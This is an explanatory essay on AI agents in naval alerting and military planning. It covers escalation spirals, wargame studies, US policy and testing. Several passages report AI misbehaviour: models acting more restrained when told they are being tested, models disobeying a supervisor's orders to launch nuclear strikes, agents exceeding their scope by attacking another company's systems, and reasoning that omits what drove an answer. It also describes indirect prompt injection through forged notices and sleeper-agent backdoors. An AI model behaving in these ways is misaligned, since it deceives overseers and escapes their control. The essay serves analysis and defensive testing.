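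If the enemy instead hid a real submarine in the southern channel, the system would still recommend that channel and estimate a 72 per cent chance of success, when the true chance was 40 per cent. A commander who knew about the submarine would choose the northern channel, with a 60 per cent chance, so the missing alert would reduce the chance of success by 20 percentage points.

An attacker can also manipulate an agent by getting it to read a document that contains hidden orders. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart, so it may follow a sentence in a document as an order. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it in 2023 against a chatbot that read web pages.

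An enemy could forge a notice like the one explaining why a cargo ship with a faulty transponder had left its lane, and a human officer might believe it too. An instruction hidden in the document could do more damage because it could affect ships that the document never mentioned. If it led the agent to lower the rank of every contact in one area, the planning agents would simulate a convoy sailing through apparently empty water.

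One partial defence is to let documents raise an alert's rank but lower it only if sensor data supports the change. This would give up much of the benefit of having an agent read notices, and an enemy could still use forged documents to fill the top of the list.

An enemy might also tamper with the model or its data before deployment. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. An alerting model with a similar flaw could pass its tests and then ignore one type of boat. Every headquarters that used the model would miss the same boats, so their separate reports would seem to confirm one another.

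An enemy could also sabotage a plan by tampering with the planning data, without causing a false alert. Raising the interceptors' recorded hit rate, for instance, would deliberately create the error in the earlier convoy example. The plan would look excellent, and the error would show only when the missiles arrived.

Agents can also exceed their assigned scope without enemy interference. OpenAI acknowledged this in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), after agents in a security test attacked another company's systems.

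### The escalation loop

A false alert becomes more dangerous when the other side reacts to it. Suppose the carrier group belongs to country A, the coast belongs to country B, and both use agents for alerting and planning:

1. A's system wrongly flags B's patrol boats as preparing an attack. It sends a drone to look at them and recommends moving an escort closer, which A's commander approves.
2. B's system detects the drone and the escort and classifies them as a threat. B's commander disperses his missile launchers and switches on more radars.
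3. A's system detects the launchers and radars, and counts them as confirmation of its first alert. Its planning agents now favour options that move more ships forward.

Each commander has approved a sensible precaution, yet both sides are closer to war. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this kind of spiral in 1976, when only people perceived threats and reacted to them.

In the third step, A's system misreads the evidence because it ignores how A's own actions affect B. Suppose the system starts with a 10 per cent estimate that B is planning an attack. In a normal week, B would be nine times as likely to disperse its launchers if it were planning an attack, so seeing them disperse would raise the estimate to 50 per cent. But A has just sent a warship towards B's coast. B might now disperse its launchers 60 per cent of the time if it is peaceful and 90 per cent of the time if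 it is planning an attack. Dispersal is therefore only 1.5 times as likely if B is planning an attack, and the correct estimate is about 14 per cent.

To make this correction, A's system needs a record of what A's own forces have just done and an estimate of how B saw it. Agents that move sensors by themselves make the correction harder, because the officer who receives the new alert may not know that an agent sent a drone along B's coast an hour earlier.

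A simple model shows when such a loop dies out. If each side answers a move of size $x$ with one of size $kx$, then after $n$ replies the size of the latest move is:

$$x_n=k^n x_0$$

| Strength of each reply, $k$ | Size of the tenth reply, if the first move was 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 1.5 | 58 |

When $k$ is below 1, each move is smaller than the last, and their total is $x_0/(1-k)$. With $k=0.8$, a false alarm leads to military moves that total five times its size before they die out. When $k$ is above 1, the moves keep growing, so even a small spoofed signal could eventually produce a large response. A third country that wanted A and B to fight would only need to fake the first move.

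If side A answers each of side B's moves with one $a$ times as large, and B answers each of A's with one $b$ times as large, the exchange grows only when $ab$ is above 1. So if B always responds with 1.5 times what A did, A can still stop the escalation by responding with less than two-thirds of what B did.

Two countries can both intend to show restraint and still escalate. Suppose each means to respond with 80 per cent of the other's move, but its sensors and analysts overestimate that move by 30 per cent. Each move is then $k=0.8\times1.3=1.04$ times the size of the one before, so the moves slowly grow.

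In this model, faster replies leave $k$ unchanged but give people less time to lower it. With $k=1.2$, moves become ten times as large after about 13 replies. Leaders have more than three days to call each other, pull a ship back or order their staffs to stop matching every move if each reply takes six hours, but only about 13 minutes if each reply takes a minute.

Joey Gagnard, a columnist for The Cipher Brief, warns that when AI systems react to each other, the time for diplomacy could shrink from hours to milliseconds. This seems too pessimistic about ships, because a destroyer at 30 knots needs an hour to sail 30 nautical miles, no matter how fast its orders arrive. The warning is more plausible for radar modes, jamming and cyber operations, which software could change directly, so both sides could look ready for war before any ship had moved.

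Scale AI argues in a white paper that speed will prevent wars, because an adversary will be less willing to attack if it knows that US forces can see more clearly and adapt faster. This could deter a country that is considering a deliberate attack, but a country that fears being attacked might give its own machines more freedom or strike before it falls further behind.

### The 2010 flash crash

The stock market provides one of the best-documented cases of automated systems driving one another. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, and most had recovered about half an hour after the worst of the fall began. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

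At 2:32 p.m., on a day when traders were already nervous, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts, then began trading them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

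In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program responded to trading volume that its own sales had helped create, just as A's system responded to launchers that B had moved because of A's escort. The futures fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. The exchange then automatically paused trading in them for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover.

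Deception may have contributed too. US authorities later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. Researchers disagree about how much his orders mattered that day.

War differs from trading in some worrying ways. An exchange could stop all trading in the futures at once, but nobody has that power over two opposing militaries. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at wildly wrong prices, but a missile strike can't be undone. Falling prices attract buyers, which slows the fall, whereas a growing fleet may lead the other side to send more ships.

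A military spiral should be far slower than the crash, as long as the commander has time to consider each move properly. Decision-support agents need her approval before forces move, whereas the trading programs bought and sold without human approval.

### Language models in crisis wargames

Researchers have studied how strongly language models react by having them play leaders or advisers in invented crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which copies of one model controlled eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models this way, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and scored how escalatory their actions were.

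All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive. It had not been trained to follow human preferences, so it was the least similar to what a military would probably buy.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and AI models played the same crisis game. The 214 experts, divided into 48 teams, responded first to a crisis between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and then to an AI weapon that misfired and caused casualties. Three OpenAI models played the game 80 times in each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10, and GPT-4o on 9.

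The models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use the AI weapon for targeting. Adding the president's instructions to the players, which included avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so a planner who asked such a model to play a cautious enemy commander might have seen no change in its behaviour.

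Users may be able to reduce escalation quite easily. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each setting. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it, in fewer than 50 words, to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. An enemy who can get text into the prompt might exploit the same sensitivity to make the model more aggressive.

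*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found much more restraint. In its three English-language crises, models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 valid decisions. When they faced losses, though, they generally chose to match the opponent's move. In the feedback model, matching means $k=1$, so the crisis would neither grow nor fade.

Newer models were far more aggressive in a simulated nuclear tournament run by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one and told only that model about the accident.

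Tactical nuclear weapons were used by at least one model in 95 per cent of the games.

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing. Full strategic nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two an accident turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

After a nuclear threat or attack, the opposing model de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The strength of the reaction also depended on which models were playing. In the same alliance crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. A military that tested its agents only against copies of themselves could therefore badly misjudge $k$.

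Payne's games are also relevant to Scale's claim that agents can help commanders "distinguish threat from bluff". In one game, Claude took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. Payne notes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect of a deadline better, with 320 games across four models. War broke out in 65 per cent of the ordinary games, 81 per cent of those with more players, and every game in which the models were told in advance which turn would be the last. Anthropic's Sonnet, which went to war least often of the four, did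 so in all 20 of its games with a known end and in six of its other games.

This matters for planning because a simulation also has an end. If it scores the convoy at 48 hours, the score leaves out whatever the enemy does on the third day, so an option that provokes a wider war could still rank first. Letting the players communicate made war less common. Going by the published totals, about 43 per cent of those games ended in war, compared with 65 per cent of the ordinary ones.

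The same model can also give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and Scale AI, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, although actual nuclear use stayed below 2 per cent. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The study concludes that such unstable answers are not a sound basis for high-stakes decisions.

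Small changes in wording can matter just as much. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a one-move scenario where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

Tests may also make models look safer than they are. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war and collected 12,800 answers. Adding a sentence that told the model it was being tested for alignment with human values cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100, with a drop in all 20 models. A military could therefore see more restraint from a model in an obvious safety test than in a crisis.

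Even clear orders may not stop an AI agent from escalating a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

### How far the games apply to real crises

A model that plays a national leader is very different from an agent that drafts options for a staff officer. Payne's prompts described one leader as unpredictable, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. Touchent's prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and didn't mention civilians. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Payne's study reveals little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis and more about how language models behave in games.

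That criticism is fair, but how models behave in games matters for agentic planning, because planning agents may use a model to play the enemy. If the simulated enemy never concedes, the system will underrate any option that relies on persuading the real enemy to back down, such as a pause or an offer to talk. Even a commander who approves every step herself could then be choosing from a list that favours force.

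People also escalate, and another War on the Rocks article points out that wargames encourage human players to act more than they would in reality. Most of the experiments with models had no human players for comparison. Lamparth's study did, and it found broad agreement between humans and models. But Reid Pauly's 2018 study of Cold War wargames found that senior American players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in a game. The contrast with Payne's 95 per cent suggests that the game format does not fully explain the models' aggression, although the scenarios were too different for a direct comparison.

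Better warning could also calm a crisis. If more accurate sensors reduced each side's overestimate of the other's moves from 30 per cent to 10, $k$ in the earlier example would fall from 1.04 to 0.88, and the spiral would die out. A commander who trusts her warning system can also wait before responding, as American officers did in 1979 when direct sensor data contradicted their screens.

These benefits come from accuracy. A system that makes the same mistakes faster does not change $k$ and gives people less time to lower it. Accurate warning on only one side may not be enough. If A's escort turns back, A's commander knows at once that the danger has eased, but B's commander also needs to see the ship turn back, and A may have spent years making its ships hard to detect.

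## The rules and tests that govern delegation

The main US rule on military autonomy covers weapons, so it may not apply to software that only raises alerts or drafts plans. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

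### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Their developers have to test them realistically against an enemy who adapts. A weapon has to finish its attack within the time and area its operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more instructions.

Supervised defences that protect bases or crewed ships from sudden or saturation attacks can skip the senior review, provided they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, are exempt too. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military needs. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to limit these waivers, and points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

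The directive would probably not cover a planning agent at a headquarters, because it excludes systems that "are not weapon systems". It also excludes unarmed platforms, such as a camera drone that an alerting agent steers, and cyberspace capabilities, such as the Army's Project Griffin.

Whether the directive covers an alerting agent depends on how engineers connect the software. The directive's glossary defines semi-autonomous weapons to include those that find possible targets and point them out to an operator. An alerting agent inside a ship's fire-control system could therefore be part of a weapon system and need the directive's tests, while the same agent could be exempt if it ran on a separate server, even if it sent the same alert to the same officer.

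If engineers later connected that agent to a launcher and let it select targets, the directive would treat the result as a new autonomous weapon, which would need both rounds of approval unless an exemption applied. This safeguard does not cover an agent that gains more influence over what the commander sees, for instance by choosing which 10 of 200 possible targets reach her screen. Just Security notes that it isn't clear where Scale AI's idea of agentic warfare fits in the Pentagon's definitions, and calls for the next update to address this.

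Faster planning could also broaden what counts as a target that an operator has selected. In one of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation it saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. This question would come up more often if commanders approved detailed plans hours in advance.

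### Policy and legislation since late 2025

Recent policy has mostly encouraged the Pentagon to delegate more. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aimed to create "an 'AI-first' warfighting force" (quoted in KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Its leading projects included Agent Network, for uses from campaign planning to carrying out attacks. The strategy argued that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its users intend. It treated testing and certification as possible obstacles to speed.

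The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a new chapter on the future. The chapter expects a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but that statement doesn't define which decisions are critical. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

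*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump issued in June 2026, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and an annual review. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. An earlier law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so legislators could learn of a revision before the public does.

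The memo also cancelled a 2024 policy from President Biden that dealt directly with decision support. That policy barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. The memo ordered a replacement within 90 days. The memo requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. A supervisor on the loop could meet that definition without approving anything in advance.

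A 2021 Pentagon memo also sets out six tenets for responsible AI, which apply more broadly than the directive but are not binding. In October 2026, the GAO published a survey of officials working on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for surveillance and tactical decisions. KJZZ reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But as traffic changes, an unmonitored alerting system could become much less accurate without anyone noticing.

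Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09 and to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models. The previous year's act was firmer about nuclear weapons, making it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's decision to use them. Neither act appears to set a similar rule for approving a conventional strike or a theatre plan.

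The 2027 bill was not yet final in October 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a Senate version would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing. That could speed up testing, but the command would be judging systems it also wanted to field.

### What the law of armed conflict asks of planners

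The law of armed conflict applies whether or not software counts as a weapon. Many of its main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Distinction means a force may attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancelling the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

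The Protocol places much of this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An agent cannot bear a legal duty, so the duty remains with the commander and staff who use the agent. The duty begins during planning, before anyone approves an option.

Suppose the possible missile launch in the strait scenario involves a launcher parked in a village. An immediate strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying it and would kill an expected 12 civilians. Waiting 20 minutes for the launcher to reach an open road lowers the chance of success to 90 per cent and the expected civilian deaths to 1. A system that ranks options by chance of success would put the immediate strike first, but the commander has a strong legal reason to wait unless the launcher is likely to fire during those 20 minutes.

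An average can also hide a risk she would want to know about. An expected 12 deaths could mean about 12 every time, or a 5 per cent chance of 240. Even with perfect estimates, someone would still have to judge whether the harm is proportionate to the advantage of destroying the launcher, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit.

The law sets no minimum time for these judgements. It requires what is feasible in the circumstances, and courts assess a commander's decision on the information reasonably available to her at the time. A crew facing a missile a minute away can therefore lawfully rely on rules that people prepared beforehand, but approving an attack on a fixed bunker in 20 seconds would be hard to defend unless other people had already done the checking.

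Agents make it harder to say what information was available. An agent might read a report that families have moved into a building beside a launcher, then omit it from its summary. The headquarters would have the report, but the commander would not have seen it. It might be reasonable for her to rely on the summary if the agent had passed good tests for such omissions, and much less reasonable if nobody had tested for them.

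The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes international humanitarian law, accepts that decision-support tools could help people comply with it, for example by providing better information about civilians. It insists that people make the legal judgements, and warns that speed and automation bias could weaken those judgements. In 2021, it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are designed to target people or whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain.

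The United States put the case for AI more strongly in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, arguing that software could make commanders more aware of civilians, improve estimates of an attack's effects, and reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence. These benefits are plausible, and the first two apply directly to alerting and planning. But an agent will protect a school only if someone has told it to look for schools and given it data recent enough to find them.

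### The UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Just Security traces the talks to 2013 and notes that the UN's New Agenda for Peace sought a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In July 2026, states still disagreed on how to define such a weapon. The expert group in these talks works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. It was due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

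Even a successful treaty would probably not cover most decision-support systems. The group's 2025 draft described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. A planning agent that gives a commander options does not meet that description, even if the commander relies on it heavily.

The UN General Assembly separately discusses military AI more generally. A December 2024 resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system, which would include decision support, but it created no binding limits. A 2025 resolution provided for informal talks in Geneva in 2026. Outside the UN, only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit in Spain endorsed principles on military AI, and the United States and China were not among them.

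### When a supplier sets conditions

Few rules cover decision support, so a supplier's contract may be one of the firmer limits on how a military can use a model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to keep two such limits. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Neither objection seems to cover agents that only raise alerts or draft plans.

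After negotiations failed, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record justifying these steps "slim". In August, the court struck down the designation under one law because it found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

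Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contract limits through Claude's training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", MeriTalk reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly built in restrictions.

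On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that no developer could promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might bring a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse thought it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

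The Pentagon's worry about refusals is reasonable even for planning. If a model refuses one legitimate request in 1,000, and a plan requires 500 requests, there is about a 39 per cent chance of at least one refusal:

$$1-0.999^{500}\approx0.39$$

A headquarters needs to find out before a crisis what a model will refuse to do, and it can do so by testing for refusals and agreeing on the limits. An open refusal is easier to handle than a bad answer that looks good. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a supplier may know more than its customers about how its model fails.

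In its June memo, the White House tells agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling an AI system, or materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would protect a commander from losing a planning tool during an operation. It would also stop a supplier from quietly replacing the version that testers had examined. However, waiting for approval might delay an urgent fix.

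### Testing the data, the agent and the people

Scale AI agrees that commanders should not delegate authority to a "black box", and wants developers to test agents throughout their life in realistic and adversarial conditions. Good tests would need to cover the data, the model, the agent's behaviour and the people supervising it, since a problem in any of them could make the alerts or plans unreliable.

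Testers can start by checking whether the data resembles the conditions of use. If they split one month of ship tracks at random, pieces of the same voyage may end up in both the training and the test data, and the model will score too well. Testing on a later month, in a different strait, better shows how the model will handle unfamiliar traffic.

For the model, they need to know whether its probabilities are right. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better:

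$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability that track $i$ is a threat, and $y_i$ is 1 if it is a threat and 0 if not. With one threat in 100,000 tracks, a useless model that gives every track a probability of zero scores 0.00001, which is nearly perfect. For rare threats, a more informative test is whether half of the alerts that the model rated at about 50 per cent were real.

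A model that performs well can still act badly as an agent, so testers should run the agent in a sandbox and record every action it takes. Even when its alert is correct, the agent may have taken a dangerous step, such as diverting the only drone that was watching a launch site. They should also feed it forged notices and broken sensor data, and repeat each scenario many times, since the agent may choose different steps on each run.

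The officers who supervise the agent need a test too. Testers can plant known errors among the agent's alerts or plans and count how many the officers find under realistic workloads. If the agent makes an error in 3 per cent of its options and officers catch 60 per cent of those errors, 1.2 per cent of options go through with an error. Suppose a better agent makes errors in only 1 per cent of options, but officers come to trust it and catch just 20 per cent of the errors. Then 0.8 per cent of options go through with an error. The agent's error rate has fallen by two-thirds, but the final error rate has fallen by only a third.

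Such tests need staff who are independent of the developer. Directive 3000.09 gives the Pentagon's operational test office a large role in evaluating autonomous weapons, but in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half. The June memo also set a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing national security AI. These methods could cover agents that the directive leaves out.

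### The limits of written reasoning

Agents can write out their reasoning as they work, which Scale AI presents as a reason to trust their alerts. But later in the same white paper, the company warns that written reasoning cannot replace an explanation. The warning is right, because a language model's account of its reasoning may omit what changed its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with hints about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, but an officer can't tell from a fluent explanation whether it includes the real cause of the model's answer.

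Suppose an agent lowers the rank of the silent cargo ship and writes that a notice about a faulty transponder explains the ship's behaviour. A tester can delete the notice and run the agent again. If the ship stays near the bottom of the list, the notice probably wasn't the reason for its low rank. Repeating this test over hundreds of cases would show how far officers could rely on the agent's explanations.

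A log of the agent's actions is more dependable than its written reasoning. The log can show that the agent opened the notice at 02:14 and never requested a picture from the drone, whatever the agent wrote. Written reasoning can still reveal mistakes, such as a notice matched to the wrong ship, but an explanation without an obvious mistake is only weak evidence that the alert is right.

### What an acceptance test should measure

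A system has to pass an acceptance test before a military agrees to use it. For an alerting system, this test should start from the number of alerts the watch can review. Suppose one system flags 99 per cent of staged threats but raises 50 alerts an hour, while another flags 90 per cent and raises 10. An officer who can review 20 alerts an hour would see only 40 per cent of the first system's alerts. If that system ranked its alerts no better than chance, she would see about 40 per cent of the threats, compared with 90 per cent using the second system.

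A threat should count as detected only if the alert arrives early enough for someone to act on it. Testers should report results separately for each kind of threat, because a good average could hide a complete failure to detect small boats. They should also search the alerts the agent demoted or dropped for missed threats, and repeat the test with jamming, decoys and wartime traffic.

A planning test should measure how much worse the recommended option is than the best one that anybody found, including the human staff:

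$$R=V(\text{best option})-V(\text{recommended option})$$

$V$ is the option's value in a second simulator that the agents did not use. If the agents recommended the southern channel for the convoy, and the second simulator gave it a 25 per cent chance of success and the northern channel 55 per cent, following the recommendation would lower the chance of success by 30 percentage points.

The test should also record how many of the listed options a force could carry out, whether the list included the best one, and whether it included any that would harm fewer civilians. It should measure the time from the commander's first instructions to an approved plan, including data preparation and human review.

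Testers should set the pass marks before they see the results, and repeat the relevant tests whenever the model, its tools or its data change substantially. Directive 3000.09 already requires a new senior review when developers substantially change the algorithms or missions of many autonomous weapons. Under a similar rule for alerting and planning agents, an agent that had learned to move cameras would need new tests before it could start choosing which threats a commander sees.
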